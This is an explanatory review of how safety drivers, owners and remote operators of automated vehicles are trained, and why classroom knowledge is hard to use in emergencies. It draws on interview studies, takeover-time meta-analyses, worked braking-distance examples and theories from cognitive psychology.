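# Why training before the job falls short for human supervisors of automated vehicles, especially in emergencies

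## Who supervises automated vehicles, and what are they taught beforehand?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose hardware and software do part or all of the driving for sustained periods. This can include steering, braking and accelerating, and in more capable systems, watching the road. Many of these vehicles still depend on a supervisor, a person responsible for watching the vehicle and stepping in, from the driver's seat or a control room. Supervisors include paid staff who test unfinished systems on public roads and private owners who bought a car with a motorway assistant.

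Supervisors' pre-deployment training (the instruction, practice and testing they complete before supervising a vehicle alone) ranges from months of coached driving to a booklet in the glove compartment. Much of it covers what the automation cannot do. The difficulty comes when the automation reaches one of those limits on the road and a collision is two or three seconds away. How much of their training can supervisors use at that moment? If only a little, what gets in the way, what do they learn on the road instead and at what risk, and which kinds of training would serve them better?

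### The human's duty at each level

The usual vocabulary comes from the engineering society SAE International (2021), whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for supervision.

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed. The driver does everything else, which includes watching the road and the system and correcting errors without waiting for an alert. Drivers have the same duty to watch when they use adaptive cruise control, a simpler Level 1 feature that keeps a set distance to the car ahead. In an example from SAE International, the feature fails to hold that distance in a bend, and the driver notices and brakes. This is a takeover, in which the supervisor brakes, steers or accelerates in place of the automation. If no warning came, the lapse is a silent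 failure, meaning an error that the supervisor must notice unaided. SAE's definition of a system failure excludes passing lapses that stem from the design limits of a Level 1 or 2 feature, so engineers may object to the word "failure" here. The distinction makes no difference to the driver, because in both cases the car is doing the wrong thing without alerting her.

A Level 3 system does all the driving inside its operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. For a traffic-jam feature, that might be slow motorway traffic in fair weather with clear lane markings. The person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must remain reachable. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people can notice without monitoring it. If the lane lines disappear for longer than the system can manage, it issues a takeover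 request (SAE's term is "request to intervene"), which signals that the human must take control. It then keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready. SAE also expects the user to feel and respond to a burst tyre that pulls the car hard to one side, whether or not the system issues a request.

At Level 4, the system needs no human within its design domain. If something breaks or the car reaches the edge of that domain, the system stops the car safely by itself, for instance on the hard shoulder. Anyone on board is a passenger and may sleep.

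A test vehicle's automation level does not always show what its supervisor has to do. A company developing a Level 4 system cannot yet rely on it, so it may put a person in the driver's seat who, much like a Level 2 driver, must watch at all times and correct errors that come without warning. SAE International still classes the vehicle as Level 4, because its levels record what the maker intends the system to do, not how well it has performed so far. Researchers do not always follow that rule. In *Challenges for automated vehicle driver training*, Merriman, Plant and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as Level 2. That label fits what the car's driver had to do, but it would be wrong under SAE's rule if Uber was building towards a higher level. Anyone comparing studies of supervisors therefore has to check what the person in each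 study was supposed to do.

An owner's duty can also change during a single trip, because the levels apply to the feature in use and not to the car, and one car can have several features. A driver might use Level 1 cruise control on the way to the motorway, a Level 3 feature in a traffic jam, and then no feature at all, with a different duty each time. Labels that fall between the levels, such as "Level 2-Plus", do not create an intermediate duty. An interviewee who had worked on the standard told SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), that Level 2-Plus does not exist and that the person in the seat is a driver, someone on call to take over, or a passenger.

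### Three kinds of supervisor

The owner of a partly or conditionally automated car usually has the least preparation. It starts with an ordinary driving licence, and licence training dates from before cars had automation. Merriman and colleagues described this training as it stood around 2020. British learners took a 50-question theory test, a hazard perception test and a practical road test. German learners also had to take lessons with a driving school, including drives at night and on the motorway. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and most American states licensed new drivers in stages, from supervised practice through low-risk solo driving to a full licence. None of these schemes tested whether a person could monitor an automated system or take over from it. In Britain most people pass at 17 or 18 and rarely train again, so an owner may first have to supervise automation decades after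 their last lesson.

What owners learn about their particular car depends on how much the seller explains and how much of the manual they read. SAE International expects makers to communicate a system's capabilities and limits by means such as the owner's manual. Heikoop, Calvert and colleagues (2020), in *A practitioner's View of Driver Training for automated driving From Driving Examiners*, asked eleven Dutch driving examiners about this in September 2018. The examiners reported that buyers often learn nothing about the assistance systems when they buy the car, and that some drivers discover functions on the road that they did not know their car had. They also said that they prepare people to operate a vehicle, not to monitor one. Examiners monitor candidates' driving as part of their own job, and they found this very demanding, said that it takes extensive training, and doubted that everyone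 could learn it.

The researchers reconstructed this one evening's discussion from minutes and memory, so it can show what experienced practitioners thought but not how common the problem is. The examiners also recommended abolishing Levels 3 and 4 because of the monitoring involved. But under SAE's definitions, that objection applies most strongly to Level 2, where the driver has to watch all the time, and to test vehicles of any level.

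A safety driver is a paid supervisor who sits in a vehicle under test and takes control when needed. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed Chinese safety drivers for *Work with AI and Work for AI*. The interviewees said that companies recruit experienced drivers and train them for anything from a few weeks to several months. No other training for the road comes as close to that of airline pilots. Heikoop and colleagues contrast ordinary motorists with pilots, who train rigorously for an automated system that arguably works in a simpler environment than a street.

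Remote operators supervise from outside the vehicle, in one of two roles. In what SAE International calls remote assistance, the operator advises and the vehicle does the driving. For example, if a driverless car stops for an object in its lane, the operator might look through its cameras, see that the object is an empty bag, and tell the car to proceed. The main risk in this role is bad advice. In remote driving, the operator brakes, steers and accelerates over a data link, and can brake too late, just as a driver inside the vehicle can. Guidance on training remote operators has lagged. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) covers the training of test drivers inside the vehicle but leaves out remote ones, on the ground that too little was then known about remote testing to give even preliminary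 advice.

### The usual stages of professional training

Safety drivers generally start with theory, then train on a closed track and later on public roads beside a coach or senior colleague. They take tests along the way, and candidates who fail have to repeat the training or leave.

Classroom teaching covers the basics of the technology, the controls, the rules of conduct, the precautions for supervising and the procedure after an accident. An instructor can describe in an afternoon every limit that the engineers know about, including those too dangerous to demonstrate. But hearing a description does not put trainees under time pressure, and a trainee who is told that the sensors may miss a low object does not learn what such a miss looks like through the windscreen or how late it becomes visible. An instructor also cannot describe limits that nobody has found yet. A system under test may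 have many of these, since testing is partly meant to find them.

On a closed track, trainees can practise taking over from the car. A coach can put a foam block in the lane, let the car fail to stop for it, and repeat the exercise until the trainee brakes firmly and keeps the car straight. But the track lacks ordinary traffic, such as cyclists and delivery vans. It also lacks surprise, because trainees know they are there to practise emergencies and will expect another foam block after the first.

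Public roads expose trainees to real traffic and the system's real errors, but trainers cannot schedule when these occur. Suppose a certain fault occurs at random, on average once in 10,000 kilometres, and a trainee covers 2,000 kilometres with a coach. The chance of meeting the fault at least once is 1 − e<sup>−0.2</sup>, or about 18 percent, so about four in five trainees would start work without having seen it. The coach cannot make up for this by creating emergencies among people who have not agreed to take part. And while the coach is in the car, someone else can step in if the trainee misses an error, which will not be true for a supervisor working alone.

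Tests can cover only what an examiner can arrange. A written test checks recall, and a practical test checks responsiveness and driving habits for about an hour, while the candidate knows someone is watching. The practical test cannot show how the candidate will respond in the third hour of an uneventful shift six months later.

Together, the stages should give the supervisor an accurate mental model, which is a working understanding of what the system can do and what it will do next. For example, a safety driver who knows that the car tends to brake late for vehicles pulling out of side streets will have a foot over the brake pedal before the junction. The stages should also lead to transfer of training, which means using on the job what was learned in training. A driver who braked for the foam block should also brake for a fallen crate on a city street in the rain. Transfer is harder to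 establish than an accurate mental model, because someone has to observe the supervisor at work or in a realistic simulation of the job.

There was little research on how best to train any of these people when Merriman and colleagues searched for it in October 2019. They found ten separate articles on training drivers for automated vehicles in three databases, and following up references brought the total to 26. None of the 26 dealt with Level 4. From these articles and 68 on conventional driver training, they identified nine themes that a course should address, including procedural skill, hazard perception, attention and mental models. Trust in the system was the only theme that came solely from the automation studies.

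### Knowing, noticing and acting

Studies of training often fail to distinguish three outcomes: knowing a limit, noticing that the vehicle has reached it, and acting correctly in time. One of the Dutch examiners' examples illustrates the difference. A driver leaves a busy motorway with adaptive cruise control still on, and the car accelerates on the exit ramp because the slow traffic that had been holding it back is gone.

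The driver may know that cruise control will return to its set speed once the lane ahead is clear. She still has to notice that the system is on and that the car is speeding up while she looks for the right lane at the end of the ramp. She then has to brake early enough for the bend, but not so hard that the van behind hits her. She can fail at any of these points. She can also succeed without that knowledge, since a driver may brake without understanding why the car is accelerating.

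The separation matters in an emergency because harm follows within seconds unless the vehicle or a person acts. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour towards a crate 30 metres ahead that its sensors have missed will reach it in about 2.2 seconds. Hard braking on a dry road (8 metres per second squared) needs about 12 metres, which leaves 18 metres, or 1.3 seconds, for the supervisor to notice that the car is not slowing, decide what to do and apply the brakes. A supervisor who first has to recall a training slide about low obstacles will probably use up that time. A safety driver in the study by Chu and colleagues described a similar problem. His company had told him that the radar often misses low objects, but he found it hard to act on that when one suddenly appeared. An interview cannot establish whether he noticed too late or noticed and then hesitated.

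Researchers need separate measures of whether people know about a limit of the automation, when they notice it, and how they act on it. A questionnaire can test knowledge. To measure noticing, researchers need to record where people look or have them press a button at the first sign of trouble. They can measure action by the timing and force of braking or steering, and by whether the car hits anything. A course can raise questionnaire scores without changing braking times, and researchers who use only a questionnaire will count that course as a success.

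## What do safety drivers say about their training?

Safety drivers get more training than most other people who supervise vehicles on the road, so they should be able to say which parts of it they later used. Chu and colleagues interviewed 26 safety drivers in China between March and July 2022, in voice calls of about an hour each. Together the drivers had worked at eight companies, and eleven of them had worked at more than one. They had done the job for between six months and five and a half years, and nine had since left it.

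All of the drivers had supervised Level 3 or Level 4 test cars that could handle most but not all driving on city streets, so much of their job was catching failures that the cars did not alert them to.

### Recruitment and exams

Besides driving experience, the companies wanted quick reactions and good habits. Sixteen of the 26 drivers had driven for ride-hailing or similar platforms, eight had driven taxis and three had driven trucks. They averaged 6.8 years of professional driving, including their time as safety drivers. Only two had a technical background, so the others had to learn almost everything they knew about the automation from the company's course, colleagues or the car itself.

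Training took weeks or months, and one driver, who had to pass three exams, said about half the group failed. But the exams focused on responsiveness and driving behaviour, and most participants said their companies did not explain in any depth how the technology worked. The same driver thought the company saw no point in teaching this to people who were not good at learning technology.

### The complaint about theory

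Many participants told Chu and colleagues that "theoretical pipe-lined training" did little to correct their mental models. They also found the theory hard to apply on the road, especially in emergencies.

Chu and colleagues do not define "pipe-lined". Judging only by the word, it probably refers to a standard course that takes every recruit through the same steps. They also say that "many" drivers made this complaint without giving a number, although they count the answers to several other questions.

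Their only example is the driver who knew that the radar often misses low objects but struggled to act on that knowledge. He added that after an obstacle has startled you, you remember the lesson and handle it better next time. That experience let him use what he already knew about the radar.

This has at least two possible explanations. Facts learned in a classroom may be hard to recall and use within a second or two, however well an instructor teaches them. Or the lesson may have lacked detail, and video of ten missed obstacles, filmed from the driver's seat, might have helped him more than a general statement. The interviews are not enough to tell these explanations apart, because most of the drivers had never taken a detailed technical course to compare with their own.

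The drivers' complaint is about theory, but they also had practical training. Chu and colleagues report that the drivers developed their supervisory skills during the weeks of coached driving. In their discussion, the researchers claim more broadly that drivers struggle to transfer their "training experience" to road tests, but their interviews support the narrower claim about theory much better.

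Drivers in a British study were happy with far less training. For *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024) interviewed six experienced bus drivers who supervised an automated minibus in Oxfordshire in 2023, and their trainer. The training took less than two days. It started with two or three hours on a disused airfield, followed by a morning in the classroom. The trainer chose this order so that his explanations would refer to things the drivers had already seen the bus do, and one driver said that going over them again in class had helped. The six then shared four hours of practice on the route, or about 40 minutes each if they split the time equally. There was no formal test, and none of the drivers wanted to change anything about the training.

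This is consistent with the Chinese drivers' complaint, because the British drivers never had to use their classroom lessons in an emergency. Flower and colleagues report no safety incident or near miss on either of the trial's two routes. The first was a 12-minute loop round a business park with a 20 mph limit. A bus left every 15 minutes, so a driver on a two-hour stint passed the same junctions about eight times. The second route was longer and faster. The drivers were also keen to be in the next stage of the trial when they gave their first interviews, and the researchers' university belonged to the consortium that ran it. Both facts may have made the drivers' accounts more positive.

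### From first impressions to a year's experience

Chu and colleagues divide the development of the drivers' mental models into three stages, which they call preparatory, initial and regular. They use "calibration" to mean bringing a person's mental model into line with what the car can really do.

In the preparatory stage, before they had access to the cars, the drivers relied on news reports and social media for information about them. Some expected too much of the technology, and others were afraid of it. In the initial stage, when training began, experience with the car and the company's guidance quickly corrected these ideas. One driver had believed what he saw on television about self-driving cars, and learned during training that he could not relax and leave the driving to the car. Another was scared to get in but felt comfortable within days. Both credited their time in the car and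 did not mention any lessons.

In the regular stage the drivers worked without a coach, and their own experience came to matter more than anything the company told them. One said it took about a year to get to know the car. Training seems to have corrected crude errors fairly quickly, such as the belief that the car could do everything or nothing. Drivers took much longer to learn where a particular car tends to go wrong.

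The British drivers had a similar experience on a smaller scale. At first they took control "for every small reason", often because the bus ran closer to the kerb than they would have driven it. One felt more comfortable after two or three weeks, which included four to six working days on the bus. By the second route, the drivers could predict some of the bus's behaviour. One knew that it braked harshly near the entrance to an old power station, and often took over beforehand to spare the passengers.

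But drivers also learned from the same experience to wait. On the second route, the bus went up on a kerb at a roundabout. The driver had not taken control immediately because the bus often went close to the kerb and usually corrected itself. Flower and colleagues report no safety incidents, so nobody seems to have counted this as one. A driver who has seen the bus correct itself 50 times has good reason to expect it to do so again, and will take control too late when it does not.

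The Chinese drivers also learned by trial and error, in city traffic and in cars still under development. They said they remembered lessons better when they learned them this way. But Chu and colleagues caution that drivers have to risk crashes and traffic violations to get the experience.

### Whom the drivers learned from

Chu and colleagues found four patterns in how the drivers liked to learn. The drivers preferred practice over theory, trying and failing over exercises that run smoothly, things they could see and touch over abstractions, and talking with colleagues over sitting through lessons.

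These preferences affected what they knew. Most could talk about the sensors, and some could give their range and settings, but few could say much about the software. One driver said that if the car suddenly stalled, he would first check the radar, the cameras and the other sensors. That is sensible when a sensor is at fault, but if the software has wrongly predicted what another driver would do, he will draw the wrong conclusion about when the problem will come back.

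The drivers depended on the engineers who sometimes rode with them to learn about the software. An engineer too busy to do everything alone might teach the driver a few commands and explain what they did. One driver got to know friendly engineers, hoping they would ask to have him on their shifts. Another said that the engineers explained things only briefly, so the drivers' understanding stayed superficial. Some drivers kept quiet when they did not understand something. One was afraid of looking incompetent in front of the boss and asked colleagues instead, who did not always know the answer. Another kept his guesses about faults to himself until he was certain, so engineers could not correct the wrong ones early.

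In the British trial, engineers from the software company were on the bus most days, and the drivers could ask them what the system could and could not do. One driver called this "a massive help". Flower and colleagues suggest keeping such experts on board for a while after formal training, or at least letting drivers ask them questions by message or phone. The six drivers still had different views of how capable the system was, even among those satisfied with their course, so the researchers recommend covering this more clearly in the induction.

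Part of the trouble may lie in the vehicle's displays. A Chinese driver who used his car every day complained that he did not know what it was thinking. In October 2021, Schrank, Kettwich and Oehl heard related complaints from nine operators of automated shuttles in three projects in and around Hamburg (*Aiding Automated Shuttles with Their Driving Tasks as an On-Board Operator*, 2024). They list a lack of system transparency, meaning how clearly an operator can see what state the system is in, among the most serious deficits of the operators' workplaces. If the screen does not show whether the car has detected a cyclist ahead, the driver has to guess, even after a longer training course.

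### Software updates and the end of follow-up

An update can make what a safety driver has learned about a car out of date. The drivers told Chu and colleagues that they had to form new mental models after each change to the algorithms or hardware. For example, an update might fix late braking at side streets but introduce a fault at pedestrian crossings, where the driver has learned to trust the car.

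Briefings did little to help. One driver said the engineers usually gave only a rough idea of what a new version was like and did not know when it might malfunction. Another described an update with many strange problems that the engineers could not explain. A third almost hit an obstacle while testing a car that an engineer, working remotely, had wrongly declared fixed. The drivers had no "standard answer" to check their expectations against, so they found out on the road whether they were right.

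A recent study of test teams helps explain why the briefings are thin. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine engineers, testers, managers and other specialists at nine companies in six countries. They list no safety drivers among the nine and do not examine driver training. But their interviewees described intermittent faults that interrupt testing, and occasional critical failures that a team may be unable to reproduce under identical conditions. One added that a model can behave differently after engineers convert it to run on the vehicle's computer. If engineers cannot reproduce a failure, they cannot tell drivers where to expect it or stage it on a track for practice.

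Even without full knowledge of an update, a company can tell its drivers which functions have changed and which of those nobody has yet tried in traffic. It can also check what experienced drivers believe about the car, though the Chinese companies seem to have done little of this. Participants said that after the "novice period", their companies paid less attention to whether drivers' mental models were accurate and did not provide adequate training or assessment in time.

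At least one operator now describes a different practice. *Behind Autonomous Vehicle Familiarisation* (2026), by the Singapore transport company ComfortDelGro, lists daily briefings before driving, reviews of in-cabin video, and refresher training with experienced instructors. This is the company's own account and includes no results, so it doesn't show whether drivers there understand their vehicles any better.

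### Company rules and the decision to take over

A safety driver's takeover keeps the car safe and leaves a record that engineers use to find the defect. These two purposes can conflict. In the systems that 23 of the 26 drivers had worked with, the automation switched off as soon as the driver took control, so a driver who stepped in early never saw what the car would have done.

Companies resolved this conflict differently. One driver's company asked its drivers to be less sensitive, so that the engineers could see how the abnormal behaviour developed. Another driver's manager insisted on a takeover at the first sense that something was wrong. In calm conditions, most drivers followed their guidance. One admitted that he occasionally broke the rules on an empty road and let the car keep behaving strangely because he was curious.

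In dangerous situations, the drivers stopped following their training. The driver who had talked about low obstacles said he could give no thought to the company's requirements then. Twenty-one of the 26 said that in a risky situation they preferred to take control themselves, even if the automation's decision might be right. One would do so even after he had repeatedly turned out to be wrong and the car right. Chu and colleagues contrast this with earlier research in which people under time pressure tended to accept an automated system's suggestion.

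The penalties drivers faced may explain some of the difference. Chinese law held the safety driver responsible during road tests, and drivers lost licence points for violations that the automation had committed. Eight participants said they faced punishment or even dismissal for accidents. But fear of blame does not clearly give drivers a reason to take over. One driver explained that drivers who take over and crash may have helped to cause the accident, while those who do not take over have failed to do their job. Several said they would grab the wheel anyway, even when it was too late to help.

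A driver can follow a rule about when to take over for months of ordinary work and then disregard it in an emergency. This isn't always harmful, since braking early is often the safe choice, but a driver may also swerve into the next lane when the car was already stopping in time. The 21 drivers described a preference, and nobody checked how often their takeovers made things better or worse.

Drivers may also get less practice at emergencies than the number of their takeovers suggests. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (He, Xia and Dai, 2025) reports a September 2023 survey of 32 people who supervised driverless taxis under test in Wuhan. Asked about the main reason for taking over, 59.4 percent named heavy traffic and congestion. Sudden situations, such as a vehicle emerging from behind an obstruction, accounted for 18.3 percent. Taking over repeatedly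 in congestion gives drivers practice with the controls but teaches them little about responding to sudden hazards.

### How far to trust these accounts

Drivers' statements about their own attention differ between studies and should be read with care. Twenty-four of the 26 drivers told Chu and colleagues that supervising took much more attention than driving, and few said that their concentration ever dropped. The six British drivers reported no difficulty concentrating either. But in the Wuhan survey, 14 of the 32 operators (43.8 percent) said they felt bored and tired after an hour.

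These answers may be compatible. The drivers in the interview study typically drove for no more than an hour at a time, on busy city streets, and some also said the work exhausted them. The setting may matter too, since it is easier to report tiredness on a questionnaire than to tell two researchers that you stopped watching the road. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the drivers may have been unwilling to admit lapses. None of these studies measured whether tired supervisors missed anything.

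The way the researchers found participants also makes the findings less certain. They used professional groups, social platforms and personal contacts, and asked participants to suggest others (snowball sampling). People tend to suggest people they know, who may share their employer and their grievances. To offset this, the researchers looked for drivers from different companies and for women, and found two women. Everyone in the sample had passed the exams, so the study didn't include recruits who failed and left. All 26 participants worked in one country, under its liability rules, with cars from 2022 or earlier.

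These problems could bias the complaint about theory in either direction. Seventeen of the drivers still had jobs in the industry and may have softened their criticism, but drivers may also find it more comfortable to blame a course than their own slow reactions. They may also misjudge what helped them, because a near miss is easier to remember than a lecture. The driver who met the low obstacle already knew from a lecture that the radar had trouble with such obstacles. Without that lecture, he might have blamed bad luck and learned nothing from the near miss.

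Chu and colleagues relied on what the drivers told them and had no measurements of their performance. A company could test these accounts with the takeover records that the cars logged for the engineers. It could compare how soon drivers from different courses braked when the car failed to detect the same kind of obstacle.

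## Why is classroom knowledge hard to use in an emergency?

In an emergency, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, recognise what it is, decide what to do and do it, all within a few seconds. Classroom teaching helps with some of these steps more than others. The safety driver who struggled with a low obstacle already knew that the radar might miss it. Knowing this could help him recognise the fault once he saw the obstacle, but it could not make him see the obstacle earlier or move his foot to the brake faster.

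### Emergencies with and without a warning

*Taking Back the Wheel* (Zhang, 2021) breaks a takeover into similar steps. The driver notices a signal or a hazard, makes sense of it, chooses a response, moves her hands and feet to the controls, and brakes or steers. The steps can overlap. For example, her foot may already be moving while she works out what the hazard is.

When a driver hears the chime of a takeover request, she knows that she must take control, although she still has to find out why. *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) classifies changes of control by whether the change is necessary, who starts it and who has control afterwards. The automation starts the change when it issues a takeover request. In a silent failure the change is just as necessary, but the driver has to notice the need for it and start it herself.

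Silent failures are hard to notice even for a driver who is watching. A car that has failed to detect a stopped lorry keeps a steady speed, but so does a car that has detected the lorry and will brake in a moment. The two look the same to the driver until a working car would start to slow down.

### How waiting uses up the margin

Suppose a car is travelling at 45 mph (20.1 metres per second) towards a stationary vehicle that its sensors have missed, and the supervisor can brake at 7 metres per second squared. The braking distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the braking rate, or about 29 metres.

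The car also keeps moving while the supervisor reacts. If she reacts in 1 second, assumed here for a quick driver, the car travels another 20 metres, so she needs 49 metres in all and must begin reacting when the stationary vehicle is 2.4 seconds away. If she takes 2.5 seconds, assumed for a slower driver, she needs 79 metres and must begin when it is 3.9 seconds away.

A small delay makes a large difference because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. A driver who starts braking half a second too late still needs 10 metres to stop when she reaches the vehicle, and hits it at about 27 mph. If she is a full second late, she hits it at about 38 mph.

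Waiting to see whether the automation copes causes this kind of delay. If the automation normally brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared, it would start to slow the car about 67 metres from the stationary vehicle, or 3.4 seconds away. To stop in time, the slower driver has to begin reacting half a second before the car should start braking. If she waits until that point to begin reacting, she has only 17 metres left when she brakes, needs 29 metres to stop, and crashes at about 29 mph. The quick driver can wait about 0.9 seconds past that point and still stop in time.

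The slower driver would therefore have to take over before she could know whether the car had failed. If she took over whenever the car approached a stopped vehicle, the automation would be of little use to her, and a company testing the car would learn little about its braking.

Classroom knowledge can still help if the driver uses it before the emergency starts, by holding her foot over the brake wherever the car tends to fail to detect stationary vehicles. If that cuts her reaction time from 2.5 seconds to 1 second, she starts braking 30 metres earlier.

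She could also steer round the vehicle, but then she needs to know whether the next lane is free. Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, measured how long people take to form a picture of the traffic around them. Thirty-four people watched traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds and then placed the cars on a plan of the road. Longer clips helped them judge how many cars there were, but only up to a length of between 7 and 12 seconds. In a second experiment, 32 people chose whether to brake, steer left, steer right or do nothing. When a clip showed a car ahead braking to a standstill, they chose correctly only 75 percent of the time after watching for 9 seconds. In the 1-second clips, the hazard ahead kept them from checking the rear-view mirror.

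The participants knew nothing about the traffic when each clip began, so a supervisor who has been watching the road should do better than they did. But a supervisor who has looked away, as the one in the Tempe crash had, is in much the same position as the participants.

### Measured takeover times

The largest collection of measurements is a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and four colleagues, also included in her thesis, which combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The researchers measured takeover time from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean takeover times in 520 experimental conditions averaged 2.72 seconds. In the 45 mph example, a driver who took that long would have to begin reacting 4.2 seconds away.

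The means for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry. To see what shifts takeover time, Zhang and her colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Comparison within a study | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower |
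| Device held in the hand | 1.33 s slower |
| Other traffic instead of none* | 0.49 s slower |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | 0.29 s slower |
| Takeover request the driver could anticipate* | 0.54 s faster |
| Takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Request with sound instead of a visual signal only* | 1.41 s faster |

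*Five studies or fewer.

The time budget is the time between the request or event and the point where the car would crash or reach the system's limit. Drivers with a larger time budget took longer to take control, probably because they checked the mirrors and settled into position first. An average from unhurried experiments therefore overstates how long people would take in an emergency. In the conditions the researchers classed as highly urgent, drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds.

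Drivers were a full second faster at their second takeover than at their first, and at 45 mph a car travels 20 metres in that time. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, but on the road a supervisor may face a particular emergency only once, without a recent rehearsal.

Only 34 of the 520 conditions had no takeover request, so there is the least evidence about the silent failures that safety drivers have to catch. Drivers in those conditions took an average of 2.40 seconds to respond, slightly less than the 2.75 seconds with a request. Within studies, however, drivers responded faster with a request. The overall averages therefore don't show that people respond faster without a warning. They probably differ because experiments without requests more often used Level 2 automation, where drivers had to watch the road anyway.

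*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a later synthesis of 51 studies at Levels 2 and 3, found a much larger benefit for alerts, with takeover times 64.7 percent shorter. It also linked heavier traffic to faster takeovers, whereas Zhang and her colleagues found slower ones. Studies with more traffic may differ in other ways, such as urgency, and comparing results across studies cannot fully account for such differences.

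Nearly all the experiments in the 2019 meta-analysis took place in simulators. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and compared the simulator results with 1,143 takeovers recorded by four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall average was 1.14 seconds, close to the quick driver's time in the example. But Liang and colleagues define takeover time as starting with a takeover request, so it excludes the time a supervisor needs to notice a silent failure. Many of these takeovers may also have been routine.

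Zhang cites experiments in which drivers with little time to take over responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Drivers may also need time to recover fully after they have control. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues cite on-road research in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to return to their normal pattern of looking at the road ahead.

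### The slow responses behind an average

Takeover times are usually right-skewed, meaning most people respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer. Those few are the most likely to crash. Zhang makes this point about her own meta-analysis and warns against using its averages to set a safe time budget. The averages also leave out participants who never responded.

An average takeover time doesn't show how many drivers would react too late. Suppose that takeover times average 2.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 1 second, close to some of the results that Liang and colleagues list, and follow a log-normal distribution, a common right-skewed shape. If the stationary vehicle in the 45 mph example comes into view 3.9 seconds away, a driver with the average takeover time just manages to stop. But about 42 percent of takeovers would be slower and end in a collision. To reduce collisions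 to 1 percent of takeovers, the vehicle would have to be visible about 7.1 seconds away. The real figures might be lower, since drivers take over faster when a situation is urgent, but the average would still be a poor guide.

The same problem affects studies of training. A hypothetical course might leave the average takeover time at 2.5 seconds but halve the standard deviation. The share of takeovers slower than 4 seconds would then fall from about 8 percent to less than 1 percent, but a researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that the course had achieved nothing.

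### Explanations for the gap between knowing and acting

Several theories could explain why a supervisor who has the right knowledge fails to use it in time. Most come from research outside driving, and they differ on which training should help.

In the early 1980s the psychologist John Anderson described how people turn declarative knowledge (facts they can state) into procedural knowledge (things they can do). A beginner works out each step from the facts, which is slow and takes up attention. With practice, the condition comes to trigger the action directly, so a driver sees an object and brakes without first recalling anything about radar. If this is the main problem, supervisors who have had only lectures will score well on written tests but brake late, and they will need practice rather than more lectures to improve. Their reactions should also slow more than those of practised supervisors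 when something else occupies them, such as a conversation with an engineer.

In 1983, Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial plant operators, distinguished three levels of behaviour. At the skill level, people act smoothly without conscious thought, as when they keep a car in its lane. At the rule level, they recognise a familiar sign and apply a stored rule. When they have no suitable rule, they work at the knowledge level and reason from their mental model, which is usually too slow for an emergency on the road. A lecture on how radar works mainly prepares a supervisor for this slower reasoning. Rasmussen's theory suggests that she would get more from a rule tied to something visible, such as "if a stopped vehicle is ahead and the display does not show it, brake".

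Rules are also limited, because people can only write them for situations they foresee. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue that "if-then" checklists cannot keep up with the number of states an advanced aircraft can be in. A test car has a similar problem, since an update can introduce faults that no rule covers. Rasmussen's theory predicts that even well-practised supervisors will respond slowly to such a fault or apply a familiar rule that does not fit.

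In the 1980s, Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders, who said they seldom compared options. They recognised a fire as a type they knew, thought of an action that usually worked, and went ahead if they could picture it working this time. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. If supervisors of automated vehicles decide the same way, they need to see many different failures, because repeating one demonstration would teach them to recognise only that one. Those who have seen more failures should also respond to earlier and fainter signs.

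In a 1988 review of research on workplace training, Timothy Baldwin and Kevin Ford described transfer, the use of training on the job, as depending on the trainee, the course and the workplace. They discussed an old principle that people transfer more of what they learned when the training and the job have elements in common. By this principle, a supervisor should perform worse the less a real emergency resembles the one she practised, however well she practised it. Baldwin and Ford also looked at what happens after the course. Skills fade without use, and a manager who tells drivers to hold back can undo a lesson about braking early.

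The remaining explanation is that the event itself disrupts people. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, a simulator study of pilots, distinguishes startle from surprise. The researchers startled the pilots with sudden, loud or immediately threatening events, and surprised them with rare, unfamiliar or puzzling ones. Startle is a brief bodily reaction that could delay even a practised supervisor for a moment. Surprise comes from a mismatch with what the person expected, and it lasts until they work out what is actually happening.

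Startle and surprise can occur separately on the road. A loud takeover alarm may startle a driver even if she understands at once what it means. A silent failure may not startle her at first, but she may lose time because she expected the car to brake. A clearer alarm would not help her then, but a reason to expect trouble at that spot might.

Disruption may also cause people to respond incorrectly, not just slowly. In 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed in Clarence Center, New York, after an unexpected stall, in which the wings lose lift. Pilots learn early in training to lower the nose in a stall. But according to *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees*, the crew pulled back on the controls and overrode the aircraft's automatic protection. One accident cannot show whether startle, surprise or something else led them to do that.

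### Airline pilots in familiar and unfamiliar emergencies

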